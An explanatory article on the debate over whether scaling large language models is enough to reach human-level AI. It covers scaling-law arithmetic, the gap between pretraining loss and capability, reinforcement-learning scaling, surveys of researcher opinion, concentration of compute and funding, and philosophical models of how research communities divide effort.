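# Skeptics of scaling inside artificial intelligence: their arguments, their reception and their record

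## What scaling means and the case that it is enough

In artificial intelligence, scaling means improving a model by increasing its size, training data and computing power while keeping the method largely the same. Since about 2020, the leading AI companies have bet enormous sums that scaling would carry existing methods to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most intellectual tasks. Some prominent researchers, including several founders of the field, think it will not. Yann LeCun, for years the chief AI scientist at Meta, has said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (quoted in Transformer, *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, 2026). Hardly anyone on either side denies that scaling makes models better, but they disagree about how far it can take them.

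### Language models in brief

A neural network is a program built from many simple units, joined by adjustable numbers called parameters. A training procedure repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures how wrong the output is, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. This approach to building intelligence is called connectionism. Its old rival, symbolic AI, starts instead from explicit rules and logical symbols that people write by hand.

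A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained mainly to predict the next token, a word or fragment of a word, in a text. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Its error is usually measured by the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large body of text. A model that gave equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). No model can reach a loss of zero, because human writing is not entirely predictable.

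This first and largest stage of training is called pretraining. Companies then train the model further, increasingly by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and reward instead of by copying examples. In the form most relevant here, as Transformer describes it, developers give the model tasks with clear right answers, such as programming problems or mathematical proofs, and a program checks each attempt and rewards the ones that pass. Reasoning models, of which OpenAI's o1 of 2024 was the first well-known example, are trained this way. They work through long intermediate steps before they answer, which takes more computation per answer.

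### Three claims under one word

People who argue about scaling often conflate three claims. The predictability claim is that a model's error falls by a regular, measurable amount as size, data and compute grow. The ability claim is that falling error brings useful abilities with it. The sufficiency claim, which most skeptics deny, is that scaling existing methods is enough to reach human-level AI. Measurements can settle the predictability claim, at least over the range measured, but the sufficiency claim is a forecast that a regular fall in error does not establish.

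The blog draft *larger language models may disappoint you* (nost, 2021) laid out the enthusiasts' argument in four steps. First, loss will keep falling with more compute and data, without any conceptual advance. Second, it could fall until only the true randomness of text remains. Third, a model that had learned every pattern in human writing would have a large fraction of all human capabilities, since writing a textbook on an obscure branch of geometry, or both sides of a debate between leading economists, is also a matter of predicting text. Fourth, loss falls fast enough for this to matter in practice. nost accepted the first three steps and disputed the last. If the abilities people care about depend on the final small reduction in loss, reaching them might take a hundred more tenfold increases in compute, and the first three steps would be true but of no practical use.

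So the dispute is partly about how much a given amount of compute reduces loss, which has a formula, and how much a given drop in loss improves ability, which does not.

### The scaling laws and their arithmetic

A scaling law, as Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, explains it, is the observation that training loss falls along a power-law curve as size, data and compute increase. On a graph with logarithmic axes the curve is a straight line. The paper that made the idea central to the industry came from OpenAI, later the maker of ChatGPT. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text, and measured the loss on text they had held back. They fitted three power laws, each valid when the other two quantities are not the bottleneck:

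- L(N) = (N₀ / N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters
- L(D) = (D₀ / D)^0.095, where D is the number of training tokens
- L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050, where C is the computing power, divided in the best way between size and data

The constants N₀, D₀ and C₀ depend on details such as how one splits text into tokens and have no deeper meaning. The exponents determine how fast the loss falls, and they are small. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10 to the power −0.05, which leaves 89% of it. A thousand times the compute leaves 71%. Halving the loss takes 2 to the power 20, or about a million, times the compute. Doubling only the number of parameters leaves 95% of the loss. These are laws of diminishing returns, as Kaplan and colleagues wrote.

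Such a slow curve was still exciting because it was smooth over more than six orders of magnitude, with no sign of bending at the upper end, and because the design of the network barely affected it. The ratio of width to depth could vary by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect. A percentage of the total loss also understates the gain, because part of the loss is randomness that no model can remove. If that part is 1.7 nats per token, a very rough estimate that Kaplan and colleagues suggested, a model that goes from 2.0 to 1.85 has cut its total loss by 7.5% and its avoidable loss by half.

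They also knew that the trends had to end somewhere. Extended far enough, their compute law contradicts their data law by predicting a lower loss than the data law allows for the amount of text in use. They estimated that the two laws cross at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten, and expected them to fail at or before that point.

The recipe for dividing compute between model size and data failed first. The 2020 fits implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and the training data only 1.8 times larger. This looks odd, because the exponents have loss falling faster with data than with model size. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a larger model needs fewer tokens to reach the same loss, so increasing size seemed the better use of a fixed compute budget. Developers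 followed the advice and trained ever larger models on roughly the same 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters and found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the compute means multiplying each by about 3.2. They attributed the difference from the 2020 result largely to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step adjusts the model and which developers lower as a run goes on. The earlier team had used one schedule for every run, and the loss measured partway through a long schedule is worse than a short run would reach with a schedule cut to its length. The 2020 fits therefore understated how well models do on less data, which contributed to the conclusion that size should grow faster than data. Many of the earlier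 models were also very small.

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the correction with a model called Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Gopher, an existing model with the same compute budget, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a large range of tests. Hoffmann and colleagues also added a minimum loss, E, to the formula, making it L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. E represents the unavoidable randomness of text.

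The episode supports the claim that scaling is predictable, because the power-law form held. It also qualifies that claim, because a "law" in this sense is a curve fitted to particular training runs, and for two years the industry followed an extrapolation that was wrong about how to spend the money.

Both papers are now old, and the companies' own loss curves are more relevant. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, measured on computer code kept out of training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the results as rare confirmation from a closed laboratory that pretraining had not stalled. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 paper and is now chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, responded with his own company's figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing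 the frontier*, shows loss still falling at both companies. These graphs plot loss against time, not compute. They are good evidence that pretraining keeps improving but weak evidence about the 2020 paper's exponents, because better data and algorithms also lower the curve.

### From lower loss to useful ability

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues wrote that researchers still had to find out whether lower loss translates into better performance on real language tasks. They added that smooth improvement in loss might hide sudden changes in what a model can do.

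GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May of that year, persuaded many people. It had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2, and it could translate, do some arithmetic and unscramble anagrams after seeing a few examples in its input, with no training specific to the task. Nobody had derived these abilities from the scaling law. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the most influential early essay on the subject, the independent writer Gwern Branwen remarked that they could not be foreseen from standard benchmark scores, and that he knew of no one who had made a numerical prediction of the scale at which they would appear.

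nost was less impressed, for a reason that still applies to a good deal of testing. When a larger model does better on a task that it knows only from a prompt, it may have become better at the task, or merely better at guessing which task the tester has in mind. With a few examples in its prompt GPT-3 scored about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had tuned on each task. Either prompting hid most of what GPT-3 could do, or the extra size had added rather little. The draft said that nobody knew which. A note of November 2021 took that back, since newer tuning methods had by then made fairer comparisons possible.

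There are better data now. In his December 2026 article Jared Kaplan set pretraining loss beside Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines results on many benchmarks. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), reported the figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
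| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are ordinary language models, and the one with the lower loss is ten points more capable, which fits the claim that lower loss brings ability. But o1 and o3, which are reasoning models, beat both at practically the same loss as GPT-4o. So lower loss does bring ability, but models can also gain a great deal of ability without it. This is because, as Kaplan states, pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. Much of the argument about what counts as scaling is about these gains in ability without lower loss.

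### The case for sufficiency

The oldest part of the case is an argument from the field's history. Sutton (2019), one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues in the two-page essay *The Bitter Lesson* that over 70 years of AI research, methods that relied on computation repeatedly beat methods built on human knowledge. In chess, most researchers had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game, but the machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves. The same happened in Go twenty years later, with learning from self-play added to search. In speech recognition, statistical methods that used far more computation beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn from data replaced hand-made detectors of edges and shapes.

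Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper, so a method that can use more of it will overtake one that relies on its designers' knowledge. Building in human knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but the gains level off and the built-in knowledge even hinders further progress. He names search and learning as two kinds of method that seem to scale without limit.

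Sutton is arguing about which methods win, and he does not claim that any existing one is enough. He later became a critic of language models himself. He also grants that modern vision networks still use convolution, a human-designed technique that applies the same small filter all over an image. Even so, skeptics cannot easily dismiss the record he describes, because so many earlier experts were sure that their own field needed built-in knowledge and were wrong.

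Gwern offered a reason, missing from the history, why a task as dull as predicting text might produce intelligence. The argument traces what a model learns as its loss, measured in bits per character, falls. Guessing at random gives a loss of 8 bits. A model that has learned only how often each letter and space occurs gets to about 5. Learning spelling and punctuation lowers the loss to 3 or 4, and learning which words tend to appear together lowers it to just under 3. At around 2 bits, sentences begin to make sense. After that, each improvement lowers the loss only slightly but matters a lot to the meaning of the text. A model that always matches "he" and "she" to the right person has an average loss less than 0.02 bits lower than one that guesses. Remembering that a character has died lowers the average by far less. People reach about 0.7 bits, and Gwern attributes the remaining gap to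 everything a model still lacks, including causal reasoning, common sense and an understanding of other people's motives.

Critics often say that only real reasoning can handle the long tail of rare situations. He argues that if they are right, a model that predicts the long tail well must have learned to reason.

From this he draws what he calls the strong scaling hypothesis. It holds that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because that behaviour is the easiest way to do well on so many different problems. He attributes a weak version to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in which scale is necessary but people must still invent the right algorithms piece by piece.

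Gwern acknowledged gaps in the argument. It had always struck him as too much like a magic trick, and he had thought scaling might require more text than exists, absurdly large models, or a different architecture. GPT-3 changed his mind because it was far larger than anything before it and its loss still followed the same curve. On that curve, a further thousandfold increase in compute would lower the loss from about 1.73 to 1.24, but Gwern said he did not know what such a model would be able to do. Readers who already doubted that loss falls fast enough to matter could agree with most of the essay without changing their minds.

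The third statement of the case comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who has staked the company on it. He says he wrote an internal document in 2017 called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", and he restated the hypothesis in February 2026 in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei thinks clever techniques matter little, and he recalled listing about seven things that do matter: raw compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and one or two points of engineering that keep the numbers stable so that training does not break down.

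Amodei now puts the chance of what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%, up from about even in 2019. He attributes half of the remaining doubt to events such as a war over Taiwan, and half to tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, writing a novel or making a discovery on the order of the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Patel found the second doubt revealing. He said that if the models really generalized, it should not matter so much whether a machine can verify the answer. Amodei replied that he already saw substantial generalization from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them.

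Amodei also conceded a puzzle that critics often raise: models train on trillions of words, far more than any person encounters. He guesses that this does not matter, because pretraining should not be compared with a childhood. A person starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, while a model starts from random numbers, so he places pretraining somewhere between evolution and individual learning. He offered this as an analogy, and it explains why scaling could work despite the inefficiency but does not show that it will.

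Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, largely agrees. The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back* reported that at Stanford in 2026 he called betting against the scaling of LLMs "quite misguided", though he also said the models still seemed much worse than people at very long tasks that need a lot of judgment.

### Reinforcement learning and computation at answer time

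The scaling laws and Gwern's essay were about pretraining. Since 2024 companies have put more and more computation into reinforcement learning, and into letting a finished model work longer on each question. Those who think scaling is enough count both as further kinds of scaling. Amodei told Patel that with reinforcement learning it is "just the same", and that performance rises in proportion to the logarithm of training time, in mathematics contests and, at Anthropic, on a wide variety of other tasks. He expects broader training to improve generalization, as it did for text. GPT-1 trained on a narrow collection of fiction and generalized poorly, while GPT-2 trained on a broad sweep of the internet and generalized much better. He says the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning are now broadening in the same way. The idea that scaling extends beyond pretraining is older than the recent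 shift. By his account, the 1.0 version of his hypothesis already covered game-playing systems, and Sutton's essay treats search, which is computation done during play, as equal in importance to learning.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, calls this a change of claim. In November 2024 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, spoke of a new scaling law for computation at answer time. Marcus replied within days, in *A new AI scaling law shell game*, that one law had quietly become three just as the original was reaching its limits. His main complaint was that the meaning of scaling had changed. It used to be a promise that one could calculate a model's performance in advance from data and compute, and companies made very expensive bets on that promise. Now, he wrote, it meant "I think it will get better, not sure how much". He added that longer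 thinking was costly and helped on only some problems. A few months later, in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) concluded that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI.

On predictability he had a point when he wrote. No public law for reinforcement learning existed then, and Patel made the same objection to Amodei over a year later. By that time there was a partial answer. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time on the question and found that the success rate follows an S-shaped curve:

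R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the success rate at the start, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B the steepness. They fitted the curve to the first half of a run of 100,000 hours, and the results of the second half were close to its prediction. So one can forecast reinforcement learning too, at least on problems like those in the training set. But the ceiling A depends on the recipe, whereas design details had hardly mattered in pretraining. More precise arithmetic in one layer of the network alone raised A from 0.52 to 0.61.

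The amount of computation needed is another difference. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord used OpenAI's published benchmark results to estimate that matching the gain from 100 times more computation at answer time takes about 10,000 times more computation in reinforcement learning. Companies could make such large increases because they started with very little reinforcement learning. According to Khatri and colleagues, the reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early open reasoning model, used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. Ord expects such increases to become impractical soon, so most further gains would have to come from longer answers, which cost more to produce.

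It is less clear from public experiments whether the gains spread beyond the training tasks, as Amodei expects. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two open models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many unrelated tasks one improved and the other got worse. The most common pattern was that a trained model solved more problems at the first attempt and fewer within 1,024 attempts, as if training had made it more reliable at a narrower range of approaches. But on one puzzle that the untrained model almost never solved at the first attempt, the range widened, and success within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. The models had only 12 and 14 billion parameters and were trained on a narrow set of tasks, which Amodei argues generalizes badly. The experiment is evidence against assuming that gains transfer automatically,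 but it is weak evidence about a frontier model trained on thousands of kinds of task.

The newer kind of training coincided with faster progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on Epoch's capability index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup began roughly when reasoning models appeared.

Marcus has since broadened his criticism. In an interview that Infobae discussed in November 2026, he said that nobody merely enlarges models any more and that companies let the public believe otherwise. He was referring to the harness, the ordinary software around a model that gives it tools, memory, permissions and checks. The Infobae columnist disagreed that companies were hiding this, since OpenAI and Anthropic both publish articles about harness engineering, but agreed that investors hear a simpler account than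 the engineering behind it.

The narrow version of the claim was that ever larger pretraining runs would be enough on their own, and no leading company works that way any more. Amodei's version has not changed, but it is so broad that it is hard to see what would refute it, since almost any new technique that improves with more computation can be counted in its favour after the fact. In the stricter, ordinary sense of the word, scaling means more of the same inputs with the method largely fixed. By that definition, the step from GPT-4o to o1 was a new method, and it added about 15 points on the index in the table above. The step from o1 to o3, which used more than ten times the compute for reinforcement learning, was mostly scaling and added 6.5 points.

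## Who was in the minority: surveys, money and the spread of research effort

Many AI researchers have shared LeCun's and Marcus's doubts about scaling, though the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have not. In three surveys between 2022 and 2026, no more than about a quarter of the researchers who answered accepted the sufficiency claim outright. But the heads of the companies that could afford to act on the claim believed it.

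### What researchers answered

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) is the oldest and most careful of the three surveys. It polled specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, in May and June 2022, about half a year before ChatGPT. Of the respondents who took a side, 17% agreed that scaled-up versions of established techniques, given any compute and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in NLP. Over 72% thought the field focused too much on scale. About half expected some important problems to need explicit representations of linguistic structure, and about as many expected them to need strong assumptions built in by experts, which Sutton's essay warns against.

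Even so, 57% of respondents agreed that recent large-scale work was a significant step towards AGI. The scaling statement was also demanding, since a single important problem that scaling could not solve would make it false. But it covered only language problems, and it allowed for any computing power that could come to exist this century.

The survey's results cover only the 327 of its 480 respondents who had co-authored at least two papers in the field's main venues within three years, about 5% of the 6,323 people who qualified. Americans made up 58% of this sample but 35% of the field's professional association, while researchers in China made up 3% of the sample and 9% of the association. Academics made up 73% of the sample, and 37% of respondents had heard of the survey through Twitter. Only a very large bias could turn 17% into a majority, and these biases could have shifted the result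 in either direction. Academics complained about corporate influence more than industry researchers did (82% against 58%), and people who made that complaint also tended to complain about scale. But Americans were about twice as likely as Europeans to think that a model trained only on text could understand language, and people who thought so were more favorable to scaling. A sample with fewer Americans might therefore have been even more skeptical.

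The figure critics quote most often comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society. AAAI (2025) surveyed its community for *Future of AI Research* and received 475 responses, 67% of them from academics and 19% from corporate researchers. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% thought scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. This question is much closer to the sufficiency claim than the 2022 one, and it covers all current approaches, not just language models.

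Respondents chose which of the report's 17 themes to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose embodied AI, which concerns robots and other systems with bodies. So the 76% is best read as a share of those who chose to answer about AGI, not of all 475 respondents. The same caution applies to another popular result, that 61.8% of those who answered on reasoning thought at least half of the techniques required for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. It is unclear what "half" means here, or whether a language model that writes and runs a program already meets the condition.

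Both surveys are old for this field. The 2022 respondents had not seen ChatGPT, and AAAI published its report in March 2025, when reasoning models were about half a year old. The closest update is a poll of 103 published AI researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in the first nine days of October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4% of them thought AGI required a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were enough, and 26.2% thought they might be.

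The drop from 76% to 52% may partly reflect a fall in skepticism, but the Cybernews poll also offered a middle answer. A person who thinks success merely possible could have ticked "unlikely" in 2025 and "might be enough" in 2026. With 103 respondents, the poll's margin of error would be nearly ten points even if the sample were random. The regional mix also differed, with 44% of the Cybernews respondents in Europe and 53% of AAAI's in North America. Some of the Cybernews answers seem inconsistent too, since more people thought AGI already existed (22.3%) than were sure that current methods were enough to achieve it. The safest reading is that outright believers were still a minority in late 2026 and that more researchers than before were probably undecided.

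Researchers' timelines have moved more clearly. Since 2016 the research group AI Impacts has been asking when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Researchers gave even odds of this by 2061 in the first survey, by 2047 in 2023, and by 2042 in a survey conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The same researchers gave 2098 for the automation of every occupation, which sounds nearly the same, so the wording evidently matters a great deal. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports a median AGI date of 2050 from a panel of experts and practised forecasters surveyed in April and May 2026. Their definition required AI to beat the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for at most five times the human cost. These timelines don't show what respondents think of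 scaling, since a skeptic may expect AGI soon because new ideas are coming, and a believer may expect it late because the existing ideas need much more compute.

This evidence covers few people inside the leading companies. AI Impacts recruits people who have published at six major venues, and its researchers think they are probably missing staff of the frontier companies, who publish less and less there. The best public sign of opinion in that group is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition for the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of such companies signed it. According to the petition, the leading companies believe that they "could be close to automating AI research". Only people who agree with a petition sign it, so the count doesn't show what percentage of employees share that view. Signatories also don't necessarily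 believe in scaling alone. One was Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who has said that the age of scaling ended around 2025 and that the field is back in an age of research, as Transformer reported. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of DeepMind, told an audience in January 2026 that AGI might need "one or two more breakthroughs", according to Fortune (2026). He would count as a skeptic on the Cybernews question, although few people have done more to build large models.

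### Why researchers misjudged one another

Michael and colleagues asked respondents to guess what percentage of their peers would agree with each statement. On average, respondents guessed that 47% would agree that scaling could solve practically any important problem. In fact, 17% did, the largest gap between guess and result in the survey.

Some of that gap may be an artefact of the answer format. Respondents guessed by choosing one of five bands, each 20 points wide, and people who have no idea tend to choose the middle one, which pulls the average guess towards 50%. This could also explain why the average guess was that 58% of respondents thought the field focused too much on scale, when over 72% did. It cannot explain the errors on questions where opinion was evenly divided. Half the respondents thought linguistic structure would be necessary, but the guesses were at least 12 points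 lower, away from the middle. The same happened with expert-designed assumptions. So researchers did overestimate how many of their colleagues had given up on structure and put their trust in scale. The respondents who called themselves completely confident in their guesses had the largest average error.

Researchers can misjudge opinion in their field like this without anyone lying. They learn what others think from talks, papers and social media, where some people are far more visible than others. Suppose the 17% who believed in scaling had posted about it four times as often as everyone else. They would have written about 45% of the posts, and a reader who took the posts for a sample of the field would have guessed almost exactly what the respondents guessed. Nobody measured whether this happened, but the conditions for it existed. Industry published the large models, and 82% of respondents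 expected industry to produce the most-cited work of the next decade.

The mistake can affect what people work on. Michael and colleagues give the example of a young researcher who avoids a topic she considers important because she thinks reviewers will not value it. If enough people reason this way, a majority can end up neglecting work it values. Michael and colleagues also suggest that, although 82% of respondents wanted more use of insights from fields such as linguistics and cognitive science, there may have been so little of that work because few people knew how to get results from it.

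### Where the money, computers and papers went

Surveys count researchers equally, even though some have much more money for their work than others. According to an AFP report in Fortune (2025), many academics in March 2025 regarded company leaders' forecasts of imminent AGI as marketing, and such forecasts help justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending. By 2026 some skeptics had raised billions for other approaches, but for most of the period researchers who doubted scaling had far less to work with.

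*The De-democratization of AI* (2020), by Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed, examined 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. It found that after 2012, when deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) took off, large technology firms and the top 50 universities increased their presence at the main AI conferences, while universities ranked below 200 lost ground. Ahmed and Wahed attributed the split to unequal access to computing power, which they called the compute divide. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023), which they wrote with Neil Thompson, found that industry's share of the largest AI models had risen from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. An academic majority against scaling could publish its doubts but not train a rival model of comparable size. David Danks, who works on philosophy and data science, complained in a discussion on the blog of the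 Computing Community Consortium, an American research-planning body, that AI had shifted from ingenuity towards computing on massive datasets.

In *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos tried to measure whether AI research had become less diverse. They identified the topics of AI preprints from their text and calculated how evenly the field spread over those topics. Diversity had stopped growing in the years before 2020. Papers with authors from companies covered a narrower range of topics than academic papers, had more influence, and leaned towards deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power. Klinger and colleagues argue that a private company has less reason than other institutions to keep alternative technologies alive, because it would pay the full cost while everyone shared the benefit. The study supports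 the worry about narrowing, but it found stagnation in diversity rather than decline, and it predates the boom in language models, so it doesn't show how narrow the field is now.

The 2025 AAAI report provides more recent but weak evidence. In its chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, 74% of respondents agreed that hype drives the directions of AI research. But only 36% of the survey's participants answered on that theme, and the question was how the mismatch between perception and reality hinders research, which presupposes that it does. Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who chaired the chapter, also warned in it about self-selection.

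Hardware can favour one approach even when nobody intends it to. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, used the title phrase for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is deep learning. Most of its ingredients existed by the end of the 1980s, but training a network consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and ordinary processors did that slowly. Graphics chips, developed for video games, turned out to do it very fast. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to detect cats. A year later another team did the same with two ordinary processor cores and four graphics chips.

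Hooker's argument complicates the record Sutton described. Computation gets cheaper over time, but some kinds get cheaper much faster than others, and since the 2010s the industry has designed chips specifically for neural networks. An approach that needs another kind of computation now starts further behind than it would have in 2010, so the poor results of rival approaches are weaker evidence against them than they appear. But people can blame the hardware lottery for almost any failure, and most ideas that fail would have failed on any chip, so the poor results are still some evidence.

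### How many labs should follow the best bet

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that even the best approach usually does not deserve every lab. If he is right, this concentration could do harm. A single scientist wants to know which method is most likely to work, but a community needs to know how to divide its scientists among methods to have the best chance of an answer. That can mean sending some of them to work on a method that everyone considers worse.

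Take ten labs and two methods, A and B. If n labs work on a method, it succeeds with probability

P_A(n) = 0.6(1 − 0.5^n) and P_B(n) = 0.3(1 − 0.5^n).

Suppose ten labs can work on method A or method B. A is twice as promising, and each additional lab closes half of the remaining gap to a method's maximum chance of success. With all ten labs on A, its chance of success is 0.60, and the tenth lab has added less than 0.001. If three labs move to B, A's chance falls to 0.595 and B's becomes 0.2625. If the methods succeed or fail independently, the probability that both fail is 0.405 × 0.7375, or about 0.30, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.70. The overall chance of success rises because the three labs were adding almost nothing to A, not because anyone has become more optimistic about B.

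If all ten labs care only about using the best method, they will all choose A. Kitcher suggested that less noble motives can lead to a better result. Suppose the labs want credit, and those using a successful method share one unit of it equally. A lab's expected credit is then P(n)/n, which falls as more labs use its method.

| Labs on A | Labs on B | Chance of some success | Expected credit, each A lab | Expected credit, each B lab |
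|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.599 | 0.060 | none |
| 9 | 1 | 0.659 | 0.067 | 0.150 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.688 | 0.075 | 0.113 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.702 | 0.085 | 0.088 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.706 | 0.098 | 0.070 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.703 | 0.116 | 0.058 |

When all the labs are on A, a lab that leaves raises its expected credit from 0.060 to 0.150, so one leaves, and a second and third follow. The labs stop moving at seven on A and three off it, because a fourth lab's expected credit would fall from 0.085 to 0.070 if it left. A split of six and four would be best, but the pursuit of credit alone brings the chance of success within half a percentage point of that optimum. The result depends somewhat on how credit is awarded. If there is a single prize, and each method is equally likely to succeed first when both work, the labs settle at eight and two, with a 0.69 chance of success.

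Concentrated funding can stop this before it starts. The first lab to leave expects 0.150 only if it can work on B as well as it worked on A. If it loses its computers by leaving, and its chance of success on B falls below 0.06, it does better to stay. The same is true of every other lab, so the community remains at 0.60. This also happens if work on A brings enough rewards regardless of the final outcome. If every lab on A gets an extra 0.1 in salaries, citations or sales, staying is worth 0.160 and leaving is worth 0.150. Language models already earn money and citations whether or not they ever lead to AGI, so the second case seems to fit AI better.

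Believers in scaling can reasonably reply that the example assumes steeply diminishing returns. If A instead works only when all ten labs pool their budgets, moving a single lab to B cuts the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.15. Large models are somewhat like this, since ten small training runs do not add up to one big one. But the diminishing returns in the scaling laws favor spreading effort. Which matters more depends on whether the abilities people want arrive gradually or only above some model size, and the laws do not settle that. The benefit of spreading effort also shrinks if A and B would fail for the same reason.

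Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg raised another objection in *Robustness and idealization in models of cognitive labor* (2011), which is that Kitcher's model assumes scientists know each method's chances of success and how many others are working on it. When their simulated scientists could see only the choices of those near them, they no longer divided their labour efficiently. The NLP survey suggests that real researchers also lack this knowledge, which could either increase or reduce the number who try alternatives to scaling. A researcher who overestimates how many others believe in scaling has an extra reason to try something else if she wants to make a discovery first, but a reason to join them if she needs them to approve her paper.

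### Keeping a second option alive for long enough

Kevin Zollman, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, studied communities that have to discover the odds, which everyone in Kitcher's model knows from the start. His simulated scientists choose between two methods, such as an old drug and a new one. Each scientist uses the method she currently thinks is better, observes how often it works, and updates her beliefs using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with. If the new drug is better but by bad luck does poorly in a few early trials, everyone who hears of them may go back to the old one, and then nobody produces the data that would correct the mistake.

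Zollman found in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) that communities with fewer connections took longer to settle on a method but chose the better one more often, because misleading results reached fewer scientists and others kept testing. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) he showed that strong initial opinions can have the same effect, since some scientists continue with the unpopular method even when everyone sees all the results. Combining strong opinions with few connections made matters worse, because the community stayed divided long after the evidence was in, so the diversity has to be temporary to help. His historical example is the stomach ulcer. A 1954 study of more than a thousand patients found no bacteria in the stomach, and most doctors dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. The idea was correct, but it wasn't revived until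 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren took it up in the 1980s.

The result about connections proved fragile. In *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor varied the model's settings and found that sparse communication helps only when the problem is hard, meaning that the methods differ little, there are few scientists, or each round brings little data. On easier problems, it mostly slows the scientists down. Daniel Frey and Dunja Šešelja changed other assumptions in *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction* (2020) and concluded that the effect of connectedness depends heavily on context.

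AI researchers are extremely well connected, since they read the same preprints within days and test their systems on the same benchmarks. If early bad luck is a risk in such a field, stubborn researchers are the more likely protection against it, even when they are wrong about which method is best. But simulated scientists in Zollman's model help one another only by producing results. Skeptics therefore offer this protection only if they build and test alternatives, rather than just write about the faults of language models.

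## Minority critics in AI before the scaling era

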